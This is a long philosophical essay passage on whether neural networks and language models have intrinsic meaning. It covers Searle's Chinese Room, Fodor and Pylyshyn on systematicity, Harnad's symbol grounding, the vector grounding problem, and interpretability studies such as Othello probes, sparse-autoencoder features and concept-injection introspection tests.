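A well-known criticism of connectionism implies that a network capable of thought might turn out to be symbolic. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argues that thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can think one thing can also think certain related things. For example, a person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Their explanation is that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. The symbol for Mary is literally a part of the symbol for "John loves Mary", and it can appear in a different position in another thought.

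Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The connectionist machine has one node that a theorist has labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", and activity in the first excites the second. Although the label "A and B" contains the label "A", the first node doesn't contain the second. They say that replacing each node with a pattern over many units wouldn't help, because a pattern can have parts that don't mean anything.

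Some connectionists proposed patterns whose parts have meanings, such as a unit for "John as the one who acts" and another for "Mary as the one acted on". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this fails for slightly longer thoughts. The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would activate the same units as the thought that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally. In both cases, these would be the units for John and Bill as the ones who act, Mary and Sally as the ones acted on, loving, and hating. To tell the two thoughts apart, the network would need a separate unit for each combination, such as "John as the one who loves Mary". The number of units would then approach the number of possible sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that there are about as many grammatical twenty-word English sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe, roughly $4 \times 10^{17}$.

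They also make a claim about labels that looks like the opposite of Chalmers's but is compatible with it. They say the labels in a network make no difference to what it does, whereas changing the symbols in a classical machine makes it behave quite differently. By labels they mean the words that a theorist writes beside the nodes of a diagram, which have no effect on the network. Their changes to symbols alter how an expression is built up, whereas Chalmers replaces one simple symbol with another wherever it occurs. A classical machine's behavior depends on the structure of its expressions but does not depend on the choice of its simplest symbols.

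Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could have structured symbols if someone used it to build a classical machine. As *Systematicity redux* explains, this leaves connectionists with a dilemma. Either they can't explain why thought is systematic, which makes theirs a poor theory of the mind, or they explain it by having networks run a classical system, which is no alternative to the classical theory.

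The second outcome would also weaken the defence against Searle. Chalmers says that a system isn't truly subsymbolic if we can redescribe it, without loss, as computing on symbols at a higher level. The units would then matter no more than the bits that encode the symbol ELEPHANT. A network that could think only by running a classical system would therefore be as exposed to the Chinese Room argument as Schank's program.

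Chalmers thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn have it backwards. The structure of a classical symbol shows how a thought is put together, but not that it is about elephants. A distributed pattern can reflect any feature of a thing, so similar things get similar patterns, and a network can treat a new example much as it treats the things it resembles. Chalmers also cites experiments, including his own, as evidence that networks can be systematic about how thoughts are put together too. *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) adds that Fodor and Pylyshyn underestimate the difference between localist and distributed representation, and that part of their argument, if it worked, would prove something "demonstrably false". The argument does seem to prove too much if it rules out structured representations in every network, since Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that a network can run a classical machine.

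Others disagree about how much of the criticism holds. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) point out that many connectionists had already tried to build structured representations, so structure can't be the main disagreement. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* accepts that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but argues that the supposed counterexamples, including Chalmers's, don't refute their conclusion.

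Today's language models easily distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", so it is now hard to argue that networks can't handle such sentences. It is still unclear whether they do it by building symbols out of parts. The design of the units doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on what training has produced inside the networks.

### Meaning from relations

A system without Chalmers's protection could still have meanings if simple symbols can have them. A defender of symbolic AI can say that the symbol ELEPHANT gets its meaning from its role in the whole system, including the facts it appears in and the conclusions it leads to. Chalmers considers this the most promising reply for symbolic systems. The meaning could be intrinsic to the system, though not to the symbol, because it wouldn't depend on an outside interpreter. Chalmers thinks Searle would answer that relating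 one meaningless item to another can't give a meaning to either.

Chalmers's reservation is that if meaning comes from the way symbols interact, it seems more natural to say that the *pattern of interaction* has the meaning than that a single symbol does. Symbolic AI would then have to give up the idea that simple symbols stand for things, which its founders Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took as basic. It would also become more like connectionism, since a pattern of interaction has plenty of internal structure.

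The network with three animals and three fruits suggests that distributed patterns, too, depend on relations. If we exchange the first two units everywhere, along with their connections, the dog and the horse swap patterns, as do the apple and the pear, but the network works exactly as before. So (0, 1, 1) was no more suited to dogs in itself than ELEPHANT was to elephants. It was the right pattern because of how it overlapped with the other patterns and what the weights did with it.

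If that is correct, networks and symbolic programs differ less than Chalmers's argument implies. In both, an item's role depends on its relations to other items. In a network, many of those relations show in the patterns. Smolensky says that patterns, unlike ordinary symbols, can be close together or far apart. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that symbols have distances too, such as the number of steps from one to another, and that what matters is whether a theory gives the *right* distances. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks having distances is enough. But in a symbolic program, a programmer has to supply the facts and rules that put ELEPHANT nearer to DOG than to APPLE, whereas training can produce such an arrangement in a network.

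Either way, the relations are all inside the system. Searle wants to know what makes a pattern about elephants rather than something else that might have the same relations to its neighbours. Law (1994), in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, defends connectionism but agrees with Searle that an isolated network understands nothing, because its words have no referents until it has causal connections to the world.

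## Connecting a network to the world

Law's isolated network is much like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters leads only to more strings. Harnad, who devised the example, compares this to a merry-go-round. He thinks an adult who already spoke another language would find the task very hard but might manage it, since scholars have deciphered ancient languages by relying on their own language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks someone learning a first language this way, unable to rely on either, would never succeed, even with the whole of Chinese literature to study.

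Harnad calls this the *symbol grounding problem*. Grounding is whatever connects a system's internal states to the things they are about, without relying on an outside interpreter. The characters in the dictionary are about horses and rivers only for people who can already read them.

Harnad (1993) argues in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* that even if someone proved that a set of symbols had only one possible interpretation, that interpretation would still come from the interpreter's mind. The problem with ungrounded symbols is therefore not simply that they have too many possible interpretations, as Searle's man who treats the characters as chess moves might suggest. So a network can't solve the problem just by becoming so intricate that its patterns fit only elephants.

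### From horses and stripes to zebras

Harnad's own solution uses sensors, a network and symbols:

1. Sensors produce something like a copy of the shapes that an object casts on them. Comparing these copies is enough to tell two horses apart, but not to recognise a horse as a horse, because there are endless possible images of horses and they shade into images of other animals.
2. A connectionist network learns which features separate horses from everything that looks like a horse.
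3. The system gives the name "horse" to whatever has those features.
4. Names combine into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" are both connected to the world in this way, "zebra" can mean a horse with stripes.

Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from this description. Descriptions can even ground words for things that nobody could detect. Harnad's example is the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it.

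Harnad illustrates how a network learns from its mistakes by imagining a world where the only food is mushrooms, some of them slightly poisonous. At first they all look alike. Eating the poisonous ones makes you ill, and avoiding the edible ones leaves you hungry. These consequences train your internal networks until you can tell the mushrooms apart.

Chalmers thought that a pattern across many units might have a meaning, but Harnad thinks it is a mistake to assign a meaning to a feature detector. In his scheme, any meaning would belong to the sensors, the network and the symbols working together. He would accept any other learning method in place of the network, but the inputs must come from objects. A network that receives only descriptions of horses relates symbols only to other symbols, so by Harnad's standard a language model trained only on text does not connect its symbols to the things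 they refer to.

### The robot reply and the Buddha statue

Searle's 1980 paper discusses the robot reply, which he attributed to people at Yale. According to this reply, a computer could understand Chinese if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that people who make this reply already concede that understanding takes more than symbol manipulation, because they add causal links to the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the characters he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms and legs. He doesn't know this, and he still understands no Chinese.

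Harnad thinks this answer fails because the man no longer does everything that the system does. He proposes a *Total Turing Test*, which a robot passes only if nobody can tell its dealings with objects, as well as its conversation, from a person's. Suppose such a robot is facing a statue of the Buddha, and Searle wants to show that it doesn't really see the statue. He has two options:

- He can take only the signals that come out of the camera. In that case he isn't the whole system, because the camera has already turned light into signals. His failure to see the statue tells us nothing about the robot, and the systems reply is correct.
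- He can look at the statue himself. He is then doing the camera's job too, but he sees the statue.

Searle can't avoid this by simulating the camera, because a simulated camera doesn't respond to light. Harnad therefore has a reason to treat sensors as special, though he couldn't find a similar reason for parallel processing when he compared his three rooms.

The first half of the argument is convincing, but the second is weaker than it looks. If Searle looks at the statue, he sees it because he has human eyes and a human brain. That doesn't show that a camera connected to a computer would see anything. So Harnad has shown that Searle can't testify about the robot, but not whether the robot sees or understands. Harnad accepts this and says that even a robot that passed his test might have no intrinsic meanings.

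The robot's protection from the Chinese Room argument comes from its sensors, not its network, so a traditional program connected to the same camera would be equally safe. If the camera is digital, the network receives only numbers, and Searle could do all of its computation by hand, though he would not be the whole robot. The argument therefore still applies to the view that the network understands because of what it computes, even if the network is inside a robot.

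Harnad could object that a brain doesn't divide up so neatly. He points out that most of it either handles sensory signals and movement or extends that work, so removing those parts would leave very little. That may be true of brains, but when engineers build a robot around a language model, the model is clearly a separate part.

### Speculation about the brain

By 1993, Searle conceded that Harnad's robot might escape the Chinese Room argument. "Maybe so, but who cares?" he wrote. He thought Harnad had added sensors because they block the argument, without any evidence about how brains produce minds. He called the idea that sensors, networks and computation might together equal the brain's causal powers "speculative neurophysiology", and said anyone who knew about the brain would find it incredible. He also thought testing a robot's behaviour was beside the point, since behaviour is only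 evidence of a mind, just as a meter reading is only evidence of what physicists study.

Searle also disliked the word "grounding". He argued that it is unnecessary if it means the same as "content" and irrelevant to the mind if it means something else.

Harnad replied that a large part of the nervous system does handle sensory signals and movement, and that any robot that deals with real objects needs sensors. He judges a robot by what it can do, not by how closely it resembles a brain, so he denied that he was doing neurophysiology. He also asked how Searle would discover which of the brain's powers are relevant to the mind. Harnad's own method is to find out what it takes to build something that can do everything a person can. He noted that natural selection has no more direct access to minds than we do, so it could only have favoured our ancestors for what they did.

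This is a good defence of Harnad's research programme, because Searle has no better way to identify the relevant powers. But it doesn't answer Searle's complaint about the word. Harnad says a grounded robot would still pick out cats when it used the symbol "cat", whether or not anyone interpreted the symbol that way. He concludes that neither logic nor experiment could settle whether this is enough for intrinsic meaning. So he and Searle agree that grounding doesn't guarantee meaning, but disagree about whether behaviour is a useful guide to it.

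### Reference and content

In his 1992 defence of connectionism, Chalmers holds that links to the world can supply *reference*, the relation between a thought and the thing it is about, but that this does not address Searle's question. Searle is asking about a kind of content that would exist even in a brain in a vat, which is kept alive while a computer feeds it the signals it would have received from a body.

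If scientists put a Chinese speaker's brain in the vat overnight, she would presumably still understand Chinese in the morning. Harnad and Law could explain this by her earlier contact with the world. A brain that had spent its whole life in the vat is a harder case for them. Perhaps its thoughts wouldn't refer to real hamburgers, but if its experience were just like ours, its words wouldn't seem like meaningless squiggles to it.

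The man in the room has the opposite problem. He has seen and eaten hamburgers, but he has no way to connect them with the characters. If someone passed him pictures along with the characters, he could start to learn Chinese. So links to the world help, but only because he already has a mind that can use them. Similar links could therefore give a network the referents that Law thinks it needs without giving it the understanding that Searle thinks it lacks.

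### The vector grounding problem

Language models compute with vectors, and they give similar vectors to words that people use in similar contexts. Their vectors are therefore less arbitrary than the symbol ELEPHANT in a traditional program. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that vectors still seem to relate only to other vectors, in a "carousel of numbers". They ask whether a model's internal states could be about anything outside language, independently of what people read into them. They first distinguish five things that researchers call grounding.

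| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a sensory representation, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | another speaker's use of "dog", so that both mean the same thing |
| Epistemic | stored information about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière think only referential grounding solves the problem. Other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations, which need grounding themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in how people reason with them. They classify Harnad's solution as sensorimotor, and object that it doesn't explain how the sensory representations are connected to the world. This objection is a little unfair, because Harnad's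 sensory copies are caused by the objects themselves.

Coelho Mollo and Millière explain referential grounding using philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. These theories set two main conditions. First, a state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information. Second, evolution or learning must have selected the state *because* it carries that information. The second condition makes mistakes possible. Evolution selected certain neurons in the visual cortex for detecting edges, so when an illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, they misrepresent what is there.

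A language model can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote its training text interacted with the world. Similarly, most of us have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others have told us about it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because learning to predict text seems to select only for success with text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument relies on the further training that chatbots receive. Suppose people choose whichever of two answers contains fewer falsehoods, and a procedure then adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. Success now depends on what the world is like, and training favours internal states that carry information about it. The model will still make mistakes, but there is now a standard by which they count as mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text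 may be enough in limited domains such as board games, where tracking the position is more efficient than memorising sequences of moves.

Grindrod objected in 2024 that such a marginal stage of training could hardly be what gives models meaning, since they were impressive without that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning, and that even very simple organisms can have meaningful internal states.

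They illustrate how separate these are with an untrained model that, by coincidence, has the same weights as a trained one. The two models would give the same answers, but the untrained model's states, they say, would be about nothing because no learning had selected them. If so, running the right program isn't enough for intrinsic meaning, which is what Searle's third axiom implies. The trained model could still have intrinsic meaning, because its history adds something that isn't in the program.

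Searle's man could run either model by hand. On this theory, the numbers on his paper would presumably be about hamburgers if he used the trained model's weights, and about nothing if he used the lucky model's. He would notice no difference and wouldn't understand Chinese either way. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they don't claim that language models understand anything, and something can represent edges without understanding them, as some neurons do.

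### Borrowed connections

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding, and whether language models could succeed just as well without grounding. The lucky model suggests they could. But Searle's axioms are about semantics, so it would still matter if a network could have intrinsic meaning without understanding anything.

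Harnad doesn't think a text-trained model has even that much. In the blog post *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he responded to an early version of the argument, which he had only skimmed. He agrees that most words get their meaning from other words, but says some must connect directly to things the speaker can recognise and handle. In a study of dictionaries, he and his colleagues found that about 1,000 such words were enough to define all the rest. Blind people can learn a lot about colour from what others tell them because they can relate it to their own experience. The same reply works for uranium, since people who have never seen any have handled other metals. A model trained only on text has no comparable experience to start from.

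In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) criticises the appeal to selection. Evolution selected frogs for tracking flies, because frogs whose eyes failed to pick out flies went hungry, whereas training selects a language model's states for producing answers that people approve of. Cojocariu says the model only borrows its raters' connection to the world. For example, if all the raters shared a false belief, training would favour the falsehood.

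Coelho Mollo and Millière partly answer this. They say they are asking *whether* a model's states have intrinsic meaning, not how they got it, and that we borrow many of our connections to the world from other people. But this doesn't show that training holds the model to the truth and not just to the raters' opinions. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes the more cautious view that if models do refer to things, it is because people's use of language has left traces in text, which training can turn into stable numerical relations.

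### Images and robot bodies

One might expect a model that learns from images to be better grounded than one that learns only from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, and the published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), maintains that a model needs neither images nor a body. Nor do they think that either is enough:

- CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its states the function of tracking anything in the world, since it succeeds whenever it makes the right match.
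- Flamingo connects an image-processing network to a language model whose weights stay fixed. Any referential grounding comes from the language model's earlier training.
- SayCan uses a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot. The model's weights don't change when the robot succeeds or fails, so having a body adds nothing to the model's grounding.
- RT-2 and OpenVLA start from pre-trained models and receive further training to turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. This may select for states that track the objects the robot has to handle.

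The conclusion about CLIP is hard to reconcile with the argument about board games. If tracking the position is an efficient way to predict moves, then tracking dogs should be an efficient way to match photographs of dogs with captions about them.

In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting cases are now models whose training links perception and action to success. Their examples are Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. These models learn from combinations of images, language, recorded movements and signals about the position of the robot's body. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training preserves some of the models' internal states because those states help the robot change the world as intended.

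This is closer to Harnad's mushrooms than anything a text-trained model does. It also partly answers Cojocariu, because a robot's grip on a cup doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a model that learns only by copying movements people recorded would still depend on those people.

Harnad would count these models' ability to describe photographs or carry out instructions as evidence of understanding, though only a robot that could do everything a person can do would pass his test. For Searle, performance is irrelevant to whether a system understands anything, and he wrote in 1993 that "what goes for the room goes for the robot." How a model learned is more relevant to his question, because its training could give its states a meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter. But that meaning would be reference, and a robot's states could refer to things without the robot understanding a word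 of Chinese.

Harnad once considered whether a symbol system might be powerful enough to pass his test with just a few sensors attached. In that case, he said, the symbol grounding problem would be a red herring. No system has passed the test, but Flamingo similarly keeps a language model fixed and trains added layers to connect it to images. It would be surprising for this to work if training on text had given the model only arbitrary relations between words.

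## What the structure inside trained language models shows

In 1990, Searle defended Axiom 3 by pointing out that the characters in the room could equally well stand for chess moves or stock-market predictions. He asked his opponents what would make it *Chinese* thinking if some undetectable Chinese thinking were going on in the room. He argued that the symbols couldn't, since there is "no limit to the number of semantic interpretations" that people can give them.

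John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought Searle had accidentally said something testable. In a draft letter to *Scientific American*, McCarthy (1989) asks what would happen if someone really tried to read a Chinese conversation as a stock-market prediction. Suppose the reader decides that the character for "dog" means IBM. He then has to find meanings for the other characters that turn the first sentence into a sensible remark about shares. When "dog" appears again, it must still mean IBM, and he has already assigned meanings to some of the characters around it. McCarthy says the new reading breaks down very soon.

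Code-breakers rely on the same effect. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another, so there are 26! possible keys, or about $4 \times 10^{26}$. Picking out one of them takes $\log_2 26! \approx 88$ bits of information. A letter could carry up to $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits, but English is so predictable that, by McCarthy's estimate, each letter carries only about one. The remaining 3.7 bits per letter help to rule out wrong keys, so the number of letters a code-breaker needs is roughly

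$$\frac{88}{3.7} \approx 24$$

McCarthy's own figure is about 20. He expected Chinese to need a longer text, but surely no more than a few hundred characters.

He admits that someone could invent a language in which the conversation really was a stock-market prediction. But the rules of that language would be about as long as the conversation and would keep growing with it, so nobody could learn them. He adds that children can learn their first language partly because what they hear fits few readings.

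McCarthy is right that the bored man couldn't keep interpreting the symbols as chess moves for long. But a code-breaker already knows English and is looking for an English message. A knowledgeable reader can recover the characters' meaning from how they fit together, and Searle could accept this as a fact about derived meaning. Harnad likewise thought that even a unique interpretation would come from the interpreter's mind. McCarthy's reply therefore removes one of Searle's arguments for Axiom 3 without showing that the axiom is false.

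McCarthy also applied the idea to the inside of the machine. He imagined a scientist who observes a program's memory while the program talks in Chinese, and matches parts of that memory with characters, facts about the world and goals. McCarthy thought that if these matches explained most of what the program does, a very different set of matches would be about as likely to work as all the air in a room is to collect at one end. He considered it "optional" to say that the program really has the corresponding beliefs, but said we have no better basis for crediting one another with beliefs. He couldn't offer this as a challenge to Searle in 1989 because no program could yet hold a sensible general conversation.

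### Programs that can hold a conversation

Programs can now converse well enough to pass for people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, and then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. They chose Llama 3.1, which had the same instructions, 56% of the time, about as often as the real people. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o 21%.

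Later studies used other languages and speech. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that judges in Finland would identify a language model more often than chance, because imitation should be harder in Finnish. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Speech was harder for machines to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly.

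Searle described a stricter test, in which even an expert can't tell the machine from a human speaker. But he granted for the sake of argument that the man's answers were perfect, so no test result of this kind can count against his argument. The results do mean that McCarthy's scientist now has real conversational programs to examine.

### An Othello board inside a network

In the best-known early experiment of this kind, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses. A single move can change the owner of many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. The researchers gave the model no board or rules and trained it only to predict the next legal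 move.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Li and colleagues excluded every game with one particular opening from the training data. These were about a quarter of all possible games, yet the model still made legal moves in them. To find out how, Li and colleagues used *probes*, small separate models that learn to predict something from a network's activations. Their best probes classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

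A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the model used what the probes found, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probes read a black disc as white. The model responded with moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Li compares the model to a crow that hears two people calling out their Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves itself. Someone then finds seeds on the crow's perch, laid out like the board. If he rearranges the seeds and the crow's next call fits the new arrangement, the crow must be using them.

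The model classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by colour. Linear probes, which look for a single direction in the activations, had failed to find "black" and "white", but Nanda and colleagues showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that such probes work almost perfectly for "mine", "yours" and "empty". When the researchers altered the model's internal board, its moves changed accordingly. Near the end of a game, however, the model seemed to rely less on the board and more on shortcuts. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with newer language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) and found that models with different designs arrived at very similar internal boards.

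These experiments support McCarthy. We could read the model's states as share prices only if 64 share prices had three levels each and changed exactly as the squares do. But the structure fits more than one reading. If we rotate an Othello board 180 degrees, or reflect it across either diagonal, the starting position looks the same and every legal game remains legal. The model's states therefore match the board in at least four ways, and nothing in the structure determines whether a particular state is about square C5 or F4. The states would also match a war game with the same rules.

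### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman made a more general objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. As *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) explains, Newman showed that it is trivial to say only that *some* relation among a set of things has a certain structure.

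A network's internal structure matches any collection of things of the right size, if we may define the relations among those things however we like. Suppose we pair each of the 64 squares of an Othello board with one of 64 coins in a jar, in any way we like, and call two coins "neighbours" whenever their squares are neighbours. The coins now have the same structure as the board, though we have learned nothing about them except how many there are.

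*Structural Similarities* replies that the objection fails if we restrict which relations count. McCarthy's point about invented languages suggests one way, which is to allow only relations with short descriptions. We can define "neighbour" for squares in a few words, but for the coins we need a list of pairs, so this restriction rules out the jar of coins as a rival.

Even then, several interpretations may still fit the evidence. For example, Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers that go round in a circle, like the hours on a clock, but with 113 positions instead of 12. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network first memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to correctly answer sums it had never seen. It had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add numbers by combining rotations. To confirm this,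 the researchers disabled the part of the network that did the rotations, then disabled everything else instead, and compared its performance in the two cases.

Suppose someone sees the network's 113 symbols without labels and has to work out which number each one stands for. There are 113! ways to assign the numbers, or about $2 \times 10^{184}$. A table of correct sums rules out nearly all of them. But if we take the right assignment and double every number, the sums still come out right:

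$$2 \times 55 + 2 \times 71 = 252 = 2 \times 113 + 26, \qquad 2 \times 13 = 26$$

The same is true if we multiply every number by 3, 4, or any other whole number up to 112, because 113 is prime. So 112 assignments fit the table perfectly, and only the symbol for zero has the same meaning in all of them.

McCarthy is therefore right that structure rules out almost every reading, and Newman is right that it may not leave only one. A model of everyday language contains far more structure than an addition table, so fewer readings are likely to fit it. But no amount of structure can determine whether a model's states are about the world or about something else with the same structure, such as how people use words.

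### Structure that a model uses

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, proposes a stricter condition. Matches between structures are so common that a match alone can't give a state meaning. The system must also use the match, and the match must explain why the system succeeds. For example, the neurons in someone's head might differ slightly in colour, in a pattern that matches something outside, but the brain doesn't use this match because nothing in it responds to the colour of neurons. The distances between states of a frog's brain might also match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used those distances, their match with the asteroids wouldn't explain its success in catching flies.

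In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark gave the names of places and events to Llama 2 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the end of each name and fitted linear probes to predict the place's latitude and longitude or the event's date. The probes succeeded, which suggests that the models had something like a map and a timeline. Probing alone doesn't show that a model uses the structure it finds. According to Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), Gurnee and Tegmark also altered the relevant neurons, and the models' answers about space and time changed.

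Williams would still ask whether the map represents the country or only which town names occur together. People often mention nearby towns together, so a chart of these pairings would look rather like a map of the country. A model that predicts words might be using only the chart, and the chart's resemblance to the country would be a side effect.

Williams reports a study by Merullo and colleagues of how language models relate countries to their capitals. When a model answers that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, some of its layers add a particular vector to the activations. When the researchers added this vector as the model was about to name a different country, the model tended towards that country's capital instead, such as Beijing for China or Mogadishu for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the cases where it worked showed that the model's answers depend on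 this relation between vectors.

The structure inside a model doesn't show whether the relation between a country and its capital is about cities or about the names of cities. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" is now the wrong answer to "What is the capital of Poland?", but it is still the best prediction of what people will write. Answering "Warsaw" therefore counts as success for a model trained only to predict text, but as failure for one also trained to give true answers. So what the structure is about depends on what counted as success in training, as it does in Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution to the vector grounding problem.

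If Williams is right, the way a structure is used can pick out one of the many domains that share it, which would answer Newman's objection. Searle's axiom would still survive, because this answer depends on the model's history and tasks as well as its program. For the Othello model, success meant predicting legal moves, which is enough to rule out the coins but perhaps not the war game.

### Features that researchers can turn up or down

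The features a language model has learned are harder to find than the board state in a model trained on Othello, because nobody knows in advance what to look for. They are usually distributed representations whose patterns overlap. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild the model's activations from a few patterns at a time, out of a very large set.

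In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them became active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentioned it in any of several languages. Other bridges activated it only weakly. The researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model now said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas before it had said that it had none.

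Research since then has traced how features combine to produce an answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe Anthropic's 2025 work on how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One process estimates that the sum is around 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and a third that it ends in 5. Together, they make 95 the most likely answer. Similarly, when the model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, the words "plays" and "sport" make sports in general more likely answers, while the name makes basketball more likely. Such a trace is a hypothesis about what caused the answer, which researchers can test by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changes.

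A feature's effects don't show that it has intrinsic meaning, since changing ELEPHANT to APPLE in one line of a traditional program also changes the program's answers. But a programmer decided that ELEPHANT would stand for elephants, while Templeton and colleagues had to discover what the bridge feature corresponded to. Searle said that only the programmers' intentions favour one reading of the symbols in the room. That can't be true of a feature that no programmer intended, though he could still say that its meaning comes from the millions of people who wrote the training text.

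### Comparing one model with another

If the world shapes what models learn, different models should develop similar structures. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) applies this idea to embeddings, the vectors that models assign to whole texts. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without seeing any text embedded by both. It maps embeddings from each model into a shared space and out again. Training rewards round trips that return a vector to where it began, and translations that are hard to tell from the second model's own embeddings.

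Translating between two models' vectors in this way is code-breaking of the kind McCarthy had in mind, since it relies only on the shapes of the two sets of vectors, which must be similar for it to work. However, the result only maps one model's vectors to another's, and neither set is about anything unless something else makes it so. The method also compares structures without changing them inside a model, so it does not show whether a model uses them.

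In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the bolder Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, those trained on images and those trained on text converge on the same representation of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence was spurious. They used 1,024 images with matching texts to compare 204 pairs of models, each with one vision model and one language model. To measure how similar two models would look by chance, they shuffled the texts so that the images and texts no longer matched.

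Some common measures of similarity between models gave high scores even when there was no real similarity. The scores rose with the number of units in a layer. They also rose when researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match, because deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Larger models could therefore look more alike merely because they were larger.

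Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects. The correction reduced the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and similarity no longer rose steadily with size. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of *neighbours*. For each image, this measure takes the ten nearest images in the vision model and counts how many of their texts are also among the ten nearest in the language model. The overlap expected by chance is about 10 in 1,023, or 1%. More able language models therefore matched the vision model more closely in which things are close together, but not in how far apart they are.

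Agreement about neighbours leaves more room for reinterpretation than the convergence Huh and colleagues claimed, just as a list of who lives next door to whom fits more towns than an accurate street map does. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, likewise conclude that the convergence claim is much stronger than agreement about neighbours can support. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that without an account of what determines a state's content, researchers may mistake accidental correlations for representation.

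Kim thinks the remaining agreement is still evidence about the world. Models with different designs and different kinds of data have only the world in common, Kim argues, so the world best explains what they share. But people chose what to photograph and what to write about, and they did so with the same interests and categories, so the agreement could partly reflect those categories. All these studies compared the models' structures without altering them, so they can't show which parts of the shared structure the models use.

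### Reports about injected concepts

The man in the room can report that he doesn't understand Chinese, and Harnad thought this report was valuable evidence. A language model can also produce statements about itself, but it was trained on many human descriptions of thoughts and feelings, so its statements may be unrelated to what happens inside it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested this by recording the pattern of activation that goes with a concept and adding it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might inject a "thought" this way, and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials he injected nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and named it correctly, for example as something to do with capital letters. Kim puts the success rate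 at about 20% for the best model under the best conditions, well above the rate for random patterns.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer. When he asked about the word, the model's reply described it as unintended. But if he had also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activations, the reply described the word as intended. The reply therefore depended on the model's earlier internal states and not just on the text.

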